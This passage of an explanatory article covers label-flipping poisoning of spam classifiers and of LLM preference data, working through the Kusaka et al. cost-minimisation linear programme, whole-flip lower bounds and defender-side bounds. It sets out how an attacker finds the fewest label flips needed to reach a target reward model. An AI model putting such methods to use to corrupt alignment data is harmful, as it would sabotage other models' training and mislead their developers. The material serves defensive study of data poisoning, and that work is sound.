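# Label-flipping attacks on training data: the least an attacker must corrupt, and how training pipelines are defended

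## Labels, preference data and what a label-flipping attacker can do

In a label-flipping attack, the attacker changes the labels, or answers, attached to some training examples but leaves the examples themselves alone, so that a machine-learning model trained on the data behaves as the attacker wants. It is a form of data poisoning, which means tampering with training data. Researchers first studied label flipping in spam and malware detectors. They now also study it in large language models, because developers train those models partly on records of which answers people preferred, and anyone with access to such a record can reverse it. Most of the research is about how few labels an attacker has to change and what a developer can do about it.

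### Labels on e-mails and labels on answers

A spam filter learns from old e-mails, each with a label, "spam" or "not spam". Training adjusts the filter until its classifications match the labels as closely as possible, and the labels are its only evidence of what spam is. If somebody has labelled a few hundred genuine invoices as spam, the filter learns to block invoices. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert describe an extreme case in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*. An adversary labels every legitimate message as spam while the defender is gathering data, and the finished filter may then block all legitimate mail.

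Most prompts to a language model have no single right answer, so developers collect comparisons between answers instead. For example, an annotator might compare two answers to the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue". One is three sentences long and mentions that air scatters blue light more than red. The other covers the same physics in two pages, with equations. The annotator records that the short one is better, and this record is called a preference label. Reversing the label makes the two-page answer the preferred one without changing the text of either answer.

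A preference label is a weaker statement than a spam label. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. The two answers can also be nearly identical in content, which makes the choice between them nearly random. This helps an attacker because a flipped label can look like an honest difference of taste.

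### What training does with a preference label

The usual way to turn comparisons into something a computer can optimise is the Bradley–Terry model. Write x for the prompt, y and z for the two answers, and r(x, y) for a score that measures how good answer y is. Then

Pr(first preferred) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it.

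A reward model produces these scores. Developers usually build one by giving a language model a new last layer that outputs a single number. They then train it to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, by minimizing a penalty for each pair equal to −log of the probability that the reward model gives to the recorded label. Suppose the model scores the first answer 2 points higher. If the label agrees, the penalty is about 0.13. If an attacker has flipped the label, the penalty is about 2.13, and training lowers it by moving the two scores towards the wrong order. The gradient from the flipped label is about seven times as large as the original label's would have been.

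In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Whatever the reward model learned from a false label therefore affects how it scores answers that no annotator compared.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. For any reward function there is a formula for the language model that best trades score against drift. The formula also works backwards, so that any language model implies a reward, namely

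r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y, π_ref(y|x) is the starting model's probability for the same answer, and β sets the strength of the drift penalty. Subtracting one answer's reward from the other's cancels the prompt term. The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes a training rule for the language model itself, which raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) note in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal model. In theory, one analysis of label flips therefore covers both methods.

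### The attacker and the attacker's position

A threat model sets out what an attacker knows, can do and wants. Kusaka and colleagues assume the attacker is an annotator who sees the whole labelled dataset and can set the label on any pair, but cannot change the prompt or either answer. They call this arguably the most realistic case for preference data, though it gives the attacker more knowledge and control than a real annotator, who normally sees only the pairs they are assigned.

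Work on ordinary classifiers assumes the attacker has even more to work with. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) give the attacker full knowledge of the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the quantity it minimises, plus separate validation data. They admit that this is unrealistic in practice, but they assume it because an attacker who knows less can do no better, so a guarantee against the well-informed attacker also holds against the others.

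Several parties could be in a position to flip labels:

- An annotator who compares answers for pay and marks some pairs dishonestly.
- A labelling contractor. Lambert describes developers buying preference data from vendors who deliver it in weekly batches, and a dishonest manager at the vendor could reach the work of many annotators at once.
- A user whose feedback goes back into training, for instance through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, give two older cases. To mislead a collaborative spam filter, an attacker may need no more than a mailbox that the filter protects. PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files, asked users to validate its verdicts on the files they submitted.
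- An intruder with write access to the stored data, or whoever runs the training platform. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a platform that picks out the pairs on a chosen topic and swaps "chosen" and "rejected" before the reward model trains on them.
- A compromised AI labeller. Many developers now have a language model judge the pairs, and the saving is large: Lambert puts a human preference label at a dollar or more and an AI one at under a cent. Someone who can rewrite the judge's instructions can flip labels at whatever scale the judge works.

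These positions differ greatly in reach. Paudice and colleagues report that attacks of the broader kind have already hit deployed antivirus engines and spam filters, but this doesn't show how often anyone has flipped preference labels.

### Neighbouring attacks

In data injection, the attacker adds new examples to the training set. This gives more freedom than flipping because the attacker writes the prompts and answers and can add any number of examples that teach the same thing. A flipper can only use the comparisons that the developer collected. If none of them concerns a certain politician, the attacker can only influence what the model says about that politician by flipping pairs that share some features with the topic. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) says that flips are harder to analyse than injection because of this restriction and because the effect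 of a single flip on the finished model is hard to predict.

Terminology varies. The attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "label flipping" for any attack in which an adversary generates training examples with incorrect or altered labels, including some injection attacks, which add new examples. A figure for "poisoned examples" in the literature may therefore count additions, which makes it a poor guide to how many existing labels an attacker would have to reverse.

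A backdoor is a hidden rule that a model follows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or a small patch of pixels. Otherwise the model behaves normally. Planting a backdoor usually means editing the training examples themselves. In BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers, the attacker adds the patch to some training images and also changes their labels. But *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a survey by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), lists a method called FLIP that plants backdoors by changing labels alone.

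Attackers also differ in how broadly they want to damage the model. An indiscriminate attack makes the model worse overall, and a developer who monitors accuracy will usually notice. A targeted attack changes the model's behaviour on a few inputs or in one respect and leaves the rest intact, which is why NIST calls such attacks "notoriously challenging" to defend against. Early attacks on classifiers were mostly meant to cause general damage, while attacks on preference data tend to target a particular behaviour. *RLHFPoison* (2023), for example, aimed to make a language model write longer answers.

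### Honest mistakes and chosen flips

Large datasets contain wrong labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) attributes ordinary labeling errors in preference data to annotation mistakes and limited expert involvement, among other causes, and treats them separately from flips by an adversary with a fixed budget. Random errors partly cancel because they push the model in different directions, but an attacker can choose flips that all push it the same way.

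Xiao, Xiao and Eckert showed how much more damage chosen label flips can do than random ones. They trained support vector machines, which separate two classes by the boundary with the widest margin, on 100 artificial data points. Flipping 20 labels at random hardly changed the error rate. For machines that could draw curved boundaries, flipping 20 well-chosen labels raised it from 3.2% to 32.4% on one pattern and from 5.1% to 40.8% on another. A variant built to withstand noisy labels coped with random flips but still suffered badly from chosen ones. These datasets are tiny and the models are old, but *RLHFPoison* reports a similar difference for preference data, where searching for the best pairs to flip lengthened a model's answers far more than random flipping did. A developer who has shown that a pipeline tolerates 10% random errors therefore still knows little about how it behaves under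 attack.

### Attack cost and the worst case

The attack cost is the number of labels the attacker flips. If a dataset has N = 50,000 preference pairs and the attacker reverses 500, the attack cost is 500 and the flip rate is 1%. The flip budget, K, is the most labels the attacker could flip, and it depends on the attacker's position. For example, an annotator who labelled 2,000 of those pairs has K = 2,000. Counting every flip equally is a simplification. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert allow some flips to count more than others, since some are riskier to make, but in their experiments they count each flip as 1.

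A defender's worst case is the successful attack that needs the fewest flips, which may be unlike any attack tried so far. Suppose a careless attacker needs 5,000 flips to produce a certain model and a careful one needs 300. A pipeline that tolerates 1,000 flips stops the first attacker but not the second. The smallest number of flips that can produce the attacker's target model is called the minimum cost. A successful experiment gives only an upper bound on this number. If 500 flips worked, the minimum is 500 or fewer.

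### The two-level problem

Finding the best flips is an optimisation problem in its own right. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, made a preliminary investigation of how these classifiers fare when an adversary manipulates the labels. A year later Xiao, Xiao and Eckert wrote the attack down as two nested problems, and Paudice and colleagues later used essentially the same form. Let u_i be 1 if the attacker flips label i and 0 otherwise. With equal prices, the attacker's problem is to

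choose u_1, …, u_N to maximise the error of the model w(u) on separate test data,

subject to u_1 + … + u_N ≤ K,

where w(u) is the model with the lowest training loss on the flipped labels.

The attacker first chooses which labels to flip, and the learner then trains on the resulting data as usual. The attacker can't set the model directly, so they have to predict how each set of flips would affect training.

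Finding the most damaging set of flips exactly is impractical because each flip can shift the boundary and so change how much damage every other flip would do. The attacker therefore cannot score labels one at a time and take the top K. The sure method is to try every combination and train a model for each. Choosing 20 labels out of 300 allows more than 7 × 10^30 combinations, which would take about 200 trillion years to search at a billion a second. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert started such a search on a 12-core workstation and gave up after a month. A faster exact method is unlikely to work in general, because the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the dataset grows.

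Researchers therefore approximate the best set of flips. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert let each u_i take any value between 0 and 1, then alternated two easy steps, refitting the classifier with the flips held fixed and re-choosing the flips with the classifier held fixed. The values settled within about ten rounds, and they then flipped the labels with the largest values until the budget ran out. On 300 examples this took about three seconds. Paudice and colleagues used a greedy method that tries flipping each remaining label in turn, retraining each time, then keeps the single most harmful flip and repeats. For 20 flips among 100 examples, this takes 1,810 rounds of training, against roughly 5 × 10^20 for the full search. However, a greedy search can miss labels that do harm only in combination.

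Neither shortcut is guaranteed to find the minimum, and in some of the 2012 results a cruder rule needed fewer flips. On one census dataset, with 100 training examples and a straight-line boundary, the alternating method had to flip 31.5% of the labels to reduce the classifier to guessing, while flipping the points furthest from the boundary took 29.5%. On a DNA dataset of the same size, even random flipping needed fewer, 43.4% against 47.8%. If one of these methods fails with a given number of flips, the defender cannot conclude that every attack of that size would fail.

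Kusaka and colleagues instead fix the model the attacker wants and look for the fewest label flips that produce it. Under certain simplifying assumptions, this problem is convex, so standard software can solve it exactly.

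## Theory: the cheapest attack as a convex optimisation problem

Kusaka and colleagues start with an attacker who knows one set of label flips that would produce the reward model they want. Many other sets usually produce exactly the same reward model, and some of them are smaller. The method for finding the smallest set assumes that training adjusts only the reward model's last layer and that the attacker can flip a fraction of a label.

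*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) had already fixed the target model first, and it proved a lower bound on how many new training points an attacker must add to reach that model.

### How labels enter the fit

In a reward model, the layers below the last one turn a prompt and an answer into a vector φ(x, y) of d numbers, called features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

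r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y).

In the language models that Kusaka and colleagues tested, d was between 3,072 and 5,120. We assume for now that training adjusts only the weights w, not the features. The feature difference for pair i is v_i = φ(x_i, y_i) − φ(x_i, z_i), so the first answer's score exceeds the second's by w · v_i.

Let p_i be the probability that the label on pair i favours the first answer. With a single annotator, p_i is 0 or 1. If seven of ten annotators chose the first answer, it is 0.7. The total penalty that training minimises is

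L(w) = −Σ [p_i log σ(w · v_i) + (1 − p_i) log σ(−w · v_i)].

Since log σ(t) − log σ(−t) = t, this rearranges to

L(w) = −Σ log σ(−w · v_i) − w · (p_1 v_1 + … + p_N v_N).

The first sum contains no labels, since they appear only in the vector in brackets, which has d entries however many pairs there are. We write this vector as Φp, where Φ is the d × N matrix whose columns are the feature differences.

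Two sets of labels with the same Φp therefore give the same penalty for every w, so training on either produces the same model. This is still true if the developer adds a penalty on large weights. It is also true if training stops early, as long as each step uses the whole dataset.

In *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* (2016), Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues had proved a general version of this for linear models. Their theorem covers the logistic penalty used here and squared error, among others, but not the standard hinge loss used in support vector machines. The 2012 attacks on those machines therefore could not use this simplification.

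*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* derives the same property from the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights. For DPO with log-linear models, it proves that reversing a label shifts the gradient by a fixed multiple of v_i, whatever the current weights are. In a log-linear model, the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of features plus a constant for the prompt. The paper also shows that the property holds for linear reward models. In more general models, the shift depends on the current weights.

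The converse also matters. At the minimum of L, the gradient is zero, which gives

Φp = σ(w · v_1) v_1 + … + σ(w · v_N) v_N.

If the pairs in the dataset cover every direction in which two answers can differ, only one reward satisfies this equation, up to a constant for each prompt that doesn't affect the language model. The attacker then gets the target reward if and only if the labels have the right Φp. Kusaka and colleagues assume this coverage, which usually holds when N exceeds d, and they checked a sufficient condition for it on every language-model dataset in their experiments.

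### The attacker's programme

Let p_O be the labels before the attack and p_A a set of labels that would produce the target reward. The attacker can take p_A from an existing attack. Alternatively, they can choose the target weights w_A directly and set each entry of p_A to σ(w_A · v_i). The cheapest attack solves

minimise ‖p − p_O‖

subject to Φp = Φp_A and 0 ≤ p_i ≤ 1 for every i.

The bars denote a norm, which measures the size of the change. The natural choice is the sum of the absolute changes, because moving p_i from 1 to 0 then adds exactly 1 to the sum. If m annotators label each pair, the number of labels flipped is m times this sum.

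The problem is convex because the average of two plans that satisfy the constraints also satisfies them, and its objective value is no higher than the mean of theirs. A solver therefore can't get stuck on a plan that is better than its neighbours but worse than a distant one. There is always a solution, because p_A satisfies the constraints, and the solution's objective value is never higher than that of p_A.

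If the attacker minimises the sum of absolute changes, the problem can be written as a linear programme, in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. Only the absolute values are not linear, and the standard way to remove them is to write each change as an increase minus a decrease, neither of them negative, and minimise the total of both. Mature solvers exist for linear programmes, and Kusaka and colleagues used one on a dataset of 160,800 pairs.

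The attacker saves flips through changes that leave Φp unchanged. If two pairs have the same feature difference, the attacker can flip either one. If they have opposite feature differences and both labels favour the first answer, flipping both wastes two flips because their effects cancel. One pair with a large feature difference can also replace several pairs with small differences.

For data injection, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) assume in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* that the attacker can find a pair of answers with any desired feature difference. They prove lower and upper bounds on the number of pairs the attacker must add, and these bounds depend on the size of the existing dataset. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, this number grows in proportion to the dataset's size.

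### A worked example

Suppose we have five preference pairs and a reward model with one feature. The feature differences are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 4, and every label favours the first answer. Φp is then a single number, and on the original labels it is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 8.

The attacker wants a reward model that can't tell good answers from bad ones, which means w = 0. Every pair then has a predicted probability of 50%, so Φp has to be half of 8, or 4. Several plans achieve this:

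| Plan | p for the five pairs | Φp | Cost | Fitted w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the labels alone | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 8 | 0 | grows without limit |
| Flip the four small pairs | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Flip the large pair | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Change every label in proportion to its feature difference | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 | 4 | 1.6 | 0 |

An attacker who started with the four small pairs would count four flips, but the minimum is one. With one feature there is only one equation to satisfy, and using the pairs with the largest feature differences first satisfies it with the fewest flips.

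On the original labels (the first row), no best w exists, because a larger w always pushes all five predicted probabilities closer to 1 without any of them reaching it. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) analyses this case, where a linear model can classify every training example correctly and gradient descent makes its weights grow towards infinity. In practice, developers stop after a limited number of steps and get a large but finite w. Flipping the label of one well-chosen pair brings w down to zero.

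### Bounds on the minimum cost

The solver gives the exact minimum for one target. Kusaka and colleagues also derive formulas for lower and upper bounds on this minimum, which show what it depends on.

Let ζ_A = p_A − p_O be the change in the attacker's original plan. Part of this change affects Φp and the rest has no effect. The useful part is

q = Φ†Φ ζ_A.

Here Φ† is the pseudo-inverse of Φ, the nearest thing to an inverse for a table that isn't square. Multiplying the change by Φ†Φ is a projection that removes every part with no effect on Φp. This leaves the change with the smallest sum of squares among all those with the same effect. Every plan that reaches the target has the same q.

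For the sum of absolute changes, the lower bound is

minimum cost ≥ (q_1² + … + q_N²) / (largest |q_i|).

Kusaka and colleagues prove the formula through the dual problem, a maximisation problem in which every trial solution gives a lower bound. A shorter argument leads to the same formula. Any plan ζ that reaches the target differs from q only by a change that has no effect on Φp, and such a change is perpendicular to q, so Σ q_i ζ_i = Σ q_i². Each term q_i ζ_i is at most the largest |q_i| times |ζ_i|, so Σ q_i² is at most the largest |q_i| times Σ |ζ_i|, the quantity the attacker minimises. Dividing by the largest |q_i| gives the lower bound on Σ |ζ_i|.

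In the example, q is −0.2 for each small pair and −0.8 for the large one. The sum of squares is 4 × 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.8. Dividing this sum by 0.8 gives a lower bound of 1, which is the true minimum.

The upper bound comes from p_O + q, which also gives the required Φp. If all its entries lie between 0 and 1, it is a valid plan, so the minimum total change can't exceed the total change it makes. This is the last plan in the table, with a total change of 1.6. That is more than flipping the large pair requires, because the projection minimises the sum of squared changes, which favours many small changes over one big one.

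The projected plan often asks for impossible probabilities, such as 1.1. Kusaka and colleagues then mix it with the original plan until every entry is back in range. Let a be the furthest that any entry of the projected plan lies outside the range from 0 to 1, and let b be the distance from the most extreme entry of p_A to the nearer end of that range. The mixture

(b q + a ζ_A) / (a + b)

is always valid, so the minimum is at most the cost of this mixture or of the original plan, whichever is lower.

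Most preference datasets have one label per pair. If the original plan consists of whole flips on such pairs, every entry of p_A is 0 or 1, and b is zero. If the projected plan then oversteps anywhere, the mixture is just the original plan, and the formula does not guarantee any saving. There may still be a large saving, but the attacker has to solve the linear programme to find out.

### Why cost falls with more pairs and rises with more features

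The constraint Φp = Φp_A has d equations in N unknowns. If d is at least N and the feature differences are independent, the only solution is p_A, so no smaller attack has the same effect. With 100,000 pairs and 1,000 features, there are at least 99,000 independent ways to change the labels without affecting the reward model, and the attacker can use all of them to look for a smaller attack.

A rough calculation shows the size of the effect when features are random. The projection keeps about d/N of the sum of squares. If the original plan flips a random share f of the labels, its sum of squares is fN, so the sum of squares of q is about fd. Spread over N labels, this gives a total absolute change of about

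0.8 √(f d N),

compared with fN for the original plan. With f = 10%, the projected change becomes the smaller of the two once N is greater than about 6.4d. With 100,000 pairs and 1,000 features, the original plan costs 10,000 flips, the projected change has a total size of about 2,500 and the lower bound is about 700.

More features have the opposite effect because each one adds an equation. Suppose a second model's features can express everything the first model's can about the pairs, and more. Kusaka and colleagues prove that any plan that produces a given reward in the second model also produces it in the first. The minimum cost is therefore at least as high in the second model as in the first.

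The five pairs illustrate this if we add a second feature whose difference is 1 for the large pair and 0 for the others, and keep the same target, a reward that is equal for all answers. The labels must now satisfy two equations. The second involves only the large pair and forces its p to be 0.5. This contributes half of the change that the first equation requires, and the small pairs must supply the rest, adding 2 to the total. The minimum rises from 1 to 2.5 because the second feature distinguishes the large pair from the small ones, so changing its label can no longer fully replace changing theirs.

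The proof assumes that one set of features includes the other and that the features don't change during training. Two different language models rarely have features related in this way, so the proof doesn't show that a larger language model is always harder to attack.

### Poisoning Cost Minimization and its synthetic tests

Kusaka and colleagues turn the theory into a method called Poisoning Cost Minimization (PCM), which makes an existing label-flipping attack cheaper:

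1. Take the labels p_A from any attack.
2. Compute the feature differences with the reward model as it is before training.
3. Solve the linear programme.
4. Round each p_i to the nearest value that the dataset can contain. With m labels per pair, these are the multiples of 1/m.
5. Set the labels accordingly.

PCM doesn't depend on how the attacker found p_A. A developer can also use it to find out how few label flips a known attack could need. On real language models, it removed 8% to 30% of the flips in an attack that made answers longer.

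The synthetic tests check the theory under conditions where its assumptions nearly hold. Kusaka and colleagues drew the features of both answers in each pair at random, using 1,000 or 3,000 features and about 10,000 to 100,000 pairs. They gave each pair 1 to 10 labels, all originally favouring the first answer, and repeated each test on five datasets.

PCM was used to improve two attacks. One flipped each label with a probability of 10%. The other used RLHFPoison to flip 10% of the labels. Random vectors have no answer length to increase, so this attack aimed to raise the first feature instead.

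When the projected change was smaller than the original plan, the minimised objective fell between the lower bound and the total size of the projected change, which were a factor of about 3 to 4 apart. The total size of the projected change was an upper bound in these tests on random data, but this isn't guaranteed in general because the projected plan can overstep the limits. The rough calculation above gives nearly the same factor, 3.2 to 3.6, because the largest entry of q is about 4 to 4.5 times the typical one in datasets of this size.

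Savings began at roughly N ≥ 5d for both attacks. With fewer pairs than that, PCM often returned the original plan unchanged.

The savings grew faster for random flips than for RLHFPoison, as expected, because random flips mostly cancel out and an optimiser can drop many of them. RLHFPoison chooses flips that all push in the same direction, so fewer can be dropped. A large saving on random flips is therefore mainly a sign that random flipping is a poor attack. Kusaka and colleagues describe this saving as growing linearly with N. However, their charts have logarithmic axes, on which growth with the square root of N is also a straight line, and the formula above suggests square-root growth.

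Rounding did little damage when N was large. Kusaka and colleagues measured the damage by training one reward model on PCM's rounded labels and another on the original attack's labels, then comparing their predicted preferences. They divided the average difference by the difference that the original attack had made to the clean model. A ratio of 0 means that PCM reproduced the attack perfectly, and 1 means that the error was as large as the attack's effect. With one label per pair, the ratio could be as low as about 0.1. More labels per pair reduced it further and hardly changed the cost.

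This is partly explained by a result about linear programmes. *Sparse Approximation Over the Cube* (2022) shows that a problem with d equations and variables limited to between 0 and 1 has a solution with at most d fractional entries. When the clean labels are 0 or 1, this solution can also be chosen to minimise the total change to the labels. With 100,000 pairs and 1,000 features, at least 99,000 labels in such a solution are already 0 or 1. Rounding error therefore comes from at most 1,000 labels, whereas the penalty that determines w is a sum over all 100,000 pairs.

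The data in these tests differ greatly from real preference data. The random features were unrelated to the labels, so the original reward model had no actual preference to learn. Features in a language model are also correlated with one another, which changes the effective number of features.

### When training also changes the features

Developers often train the whole network, so the features change along with the weights, and several different reward models may fit the labels equally well. The result depends on the starting point and the training algorithm, so the attacker can't be certain of getting the target.

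Kusaka and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful if the target reward is among the best fits, whether or not training would find it. This is the cautious choice for a defender, since an attack that fails even by this looser definition can't work in practice.

Under this definition, the features can take whatever form makes the target cheapest. In the extreme case they shrink to one number per pair, the target margin s_i, which is the lead that the target reward gives to the first answer over the second. The d equations become one:

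s_1 p_1 + … + s_N p_N = the same sum with the labels p_A.

This works like the five-pair example, with margins in place of feature differences. Among the pairs whose flips move the sum in the required direction, the attacker flips those with the largest margins first and continues until the equation holds. The last flip may be fractional. Suppose the original plan reverses 300 pairs on which the target reward is 1 point higher for the newly chosen answer. Reversing 100 pairs with a margin of 3 points changes the sum by the same amount, so the attacker needs only a third as many flips.

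This equation must hold because otherwise multiplying the whole target reward by some number slightly above or below 1 would fit the labels better, and the target would not be a best fit. But the equation does not account for training's ability to improve the fit by changing the features as well. For the constant reward in the five-pair example, every margin is zero, so the equation becomes 0 = 0 and the bound is zero flips, although no sensible training run on five clean labels would settle on a constant reward.

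Kusaka and colleagues say this bound may be too conservative for a defender. Training can end at a different solution or stop before reaching the best fit, and the network may not contain the required one-number features.

If the attacker knows the features of the finished target model, the fixed-feature programme with those features also gives an upper bound on the corruption needed under the relaxed definition, because letting the features vary can only reduce that amount. An attacker doesn't normally know the final features, so PCM uses the initial ones and has no proof of success when the whole network trains.

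### What the idealisations change

The theory lets the attacker set each p_i to any value between 0 and 1. In the original example of five pairs with one feature, suppose the attacker plans to flip two of the small pairs. This gives Φp = 6 and a fitted w of about 0.5. Solving the linear programme gives a plan that needs only half a flip, on the large pair, instead of two full flips.

With one label per pair, the attacker can't make half a flip. Rounding up to a whole flip gives w = 0, and rounding down to none restores the original labels, on which w grows without limit. The smallest set of whole flips that gives exactly Φp = 6 is still to flip two small pairs, which is four times as many flips as in the fractional plan. With two labels per pair, however, the attacker can hit the target exactly by flipping one of the two labels on the large pair, whereas the original plan would have needed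 four flips.

The fractional minimum is therefore a lower bound on how much an attacker must corrupt when flipping whole labels, but the true minimum may be several times higher. Finding this true minimum is NP-hard in general.

A more serious limitation for defenders is that the programme requires the exact target, while an attacker may accept something close to it that can take fewer flips. If an attacker in the five-pair example only wants to weaken the reward model, a w of 0.5 may be enough, and it takes half as many flips as a w of 0 when fractional flips are allowed. Even if a defender proves that one reward model takes at least 1,000 flips, a nearly identical one might take only 800. The defender would have to find the minimum over every reward model that does the harm in question.

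The theory also assumes that training reaches the exact best fit. This matters less when the features are fixed, because labels with the same Φp give the same penalty at every w. Two full-dataset training runs on such labels therefore have the same weights at every step if they start from the same point. With small batches the runs can differ, because each batch contains different pairs, so the result can depend on which labels the attacker chose. When the features also change, training can proceed differently on labels that had the same Φp at the start.

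The lower bound on how much an attacker must corrupt also holds for an attacker who doesn't know all the labels and features, but this attacker may need to corrupt far more than the upper bound.

### What k untrusted labels can reach

For a developer, the practical question is what could happen if an untrusted annotator labels k of the pairs. The obvious answer is that the labels can end up at most k flips away from the honest ones. Kusaka and colleagues point out that the set of reward models at risk can be much wider than this suggests. They recommend preparing for every target p for which

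(q_1² + … + q_N²) / (largest |q_i|) ≤ k, where q = Φ†Φ(p − p_O).

Many of these targets have labels that differ from the honest ones in far more than k places, but a different set of k or fewer flips may have the same effect on Φp. In the five-pair example with one feature, flipping the four small pairs gives a target that is in the set for k = 1. The difference between the two sets is largest when N is much greater than d.

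Because the formula comes from the lower bound, k flips can't produce a target outside the set in a model with fixed features, but a target inside it may still need more than k flips. With the random features above, for example, the lower bound was about 700 and the projected change about 2,500. A developer worried about 1,000 untrusted labels can't rule out that target with the formula and would have to solve the linear programme.

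The set also assumes that the annotator can choose any k pairs in the dataset to flip. If the annotator can only label k assigned pairs, the developer can get a more precise answer by holding all the other labels fixed and letting the k assigned values of p vary between 0 and 1. This gives every Φp, and so every reward model, that the annotator could produce, and the developer doesn't need to know what the honest labels on those k pairs would have been.

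Which pairs an annotator labels can matter as much as how many. In the five-pair example, an annotator who controls one small pair can reduce w only to about 1.15, which leaves the reward model ranking every pair correctly, while one who controls the large pair can bring w to 0. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* notes that a developer can calculate, before training starts, how far each flip would shift the gradient, and that the result is the same whichever answer the label favours. Developers could therefore identify the pairs with the largest feature differences before anyone labels them, and give those pairs to the annotators they trust most.

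## Theory: how many whole labels must be flipped

The linear programme lets an attacker flip half a label, which is impossible when each pair has only one label. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai) studies the problem when only whole labels can be flipped. It gives lower bounds on the number of flips needed and conditions under which no attack of a given size can work. Its main results are for DPO with a log-linear model.

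### How one flip changes the gradient

Let θ be the model's weights and θ_ref the starting model's weights. Let c_i be the features of the chosen answer in pair i minus those of the rejected one, so c_i is either v_i or −v_i. The model's lead for the chosen answer is

m_i = β (θ − θ_ref) · c_i,

and the DPO penalty for the pair is −log σ(m_i). The gradient of this penalty is −β σ(−m_i) c_i. If an attacker flips the label, the gradient becomes β σ(m_i) c_i. Since σ(m_i) + σ(−m_i) = 1, the flip changes the gradient by exactly

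β c_i.

The change in the gradient caused by a flip does not depend on the weights θ. If the model gives the recorded label a probability of 88%, the flip takes the gradient from −0.12β c_i to 0.88β c_i. If the probability is 50%, the gradient goes from −0.5β c_i to 0.5β c_i. The shift is β c_i in both cases, so an attacker can add up the effects of several flips.

For a neural network that trains all its weights, θ doesn't drop out, but an attacker can still calculate the shifts at the target weights. Yang and colleagues show that if these shifts cancel the gradient at those weights, training could stop there. The loss can have many such points, though, so training may stop at a different one.

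### Choosing a set of labels

Yang and colleagues add a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖² to the DPO loss. The penalized loss has a single minimum, at the only point where its gradient is zero. The attacker wants that minimum to fall at the target weights θ†.

Let g† be the gradient of the clean loss at θ†, which measures how strongly the honest labels push the model away from the target. As in the two-level problem, let u_i be 1 if the attacker flips label i and 0 otherwise. The attacker then has to

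minimise u_1 + … + u_N

subject to u_1 β c_1 + … + u_N β c_N = −g†.

If we let each u_i take any value between 0 and 1, this becomes Kusaka and colleagues' linear programme. For a reward model with fixed features and no penalty on the weights, the clean gradient at the target is Φp_A − Φp_O, so both problems require the same change to Φp.

In the example with five pairs and one feature, the shifts are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 4 if β = 1. For the target w = 0, the clean gradient is 4 − 8 = −4, so the shifts of the flipped pairs must add up to 4. Flipping the pair with shift 4 is enough. A target that requires a total shift of 1.5 can be reached by flipping fractions of labels, but not by flipping only whole labels.

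This second case is the usual one, because N labels can be set in only 2^N ways, so at most 2^N models are reachable, while the weights can take infinitely many values. An attacker will normally accept an approximate solution, in which the chosen shifts cancel g† except for a remainder of length at most τ. Yang and colleagues prove that the trained weights then lie within τ/κ of the target, where κ is the smallest curvature of the loss in any direction. The weight penalty alone makes κ at least λ.

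Even deciding whether any set of flips comes within the tolerance is NP-hard in general. It is already NP-hard with one feature, because the problem then includes subset sum, the standard NP-hard problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers on a list add up to a given total.

NP-hardness gives a developer little protection, though. It concerns the hardest cases, and an attacker can do plenty of damage with slightly more flips than the minimum. When N is much larger than d, the attacker can also round the linear programme's solution with little error.

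### A lower bound on the number of flips

If every answer's feature vector has a length of at most 1, the difference between two of them has a length of at most 2. One flip then shifts the gradient by at most 2β. The attacker has to cancel a gradient of length ‖g†‖, so

number of flips ≥ ‖g†‖ / (2β).

Suppose β = 0.1 and ‖g†‖ = 200. Each flip moves the gradient by at most 0.2, so the attacker needs at least 1,000 flips. An attacker who accepts a remainder of τ = 20 needs at least (200 − 20) / 0.2 = 900 flips.

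A developer can calculate this bound with one pass over the data at the target weights, without training anything. If the features are not scaled to length 1, the longest shift in the dataset, B, replaces 2β. Using B also improves the bound when all the shifts are short. If the longest shift in the example were 0.05, the attacker would need at least 4,000 flips.

The calculation requires trustworthy labels. If the attacker has already flipped enough of them to reach the target exactly, the gradient at the target is zero, and so is the bound.

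Yang and colleagues point out that a smaller β makes each flip weaker, so cancelling a fixed g† may take more flips. But changing β also changes g†, because the part of g† that comes from the data is multiplied by β. A developer therefore can't count on dividing β by ten to make an attacker flip ten times as many labels.

### When no attack with K flips exists

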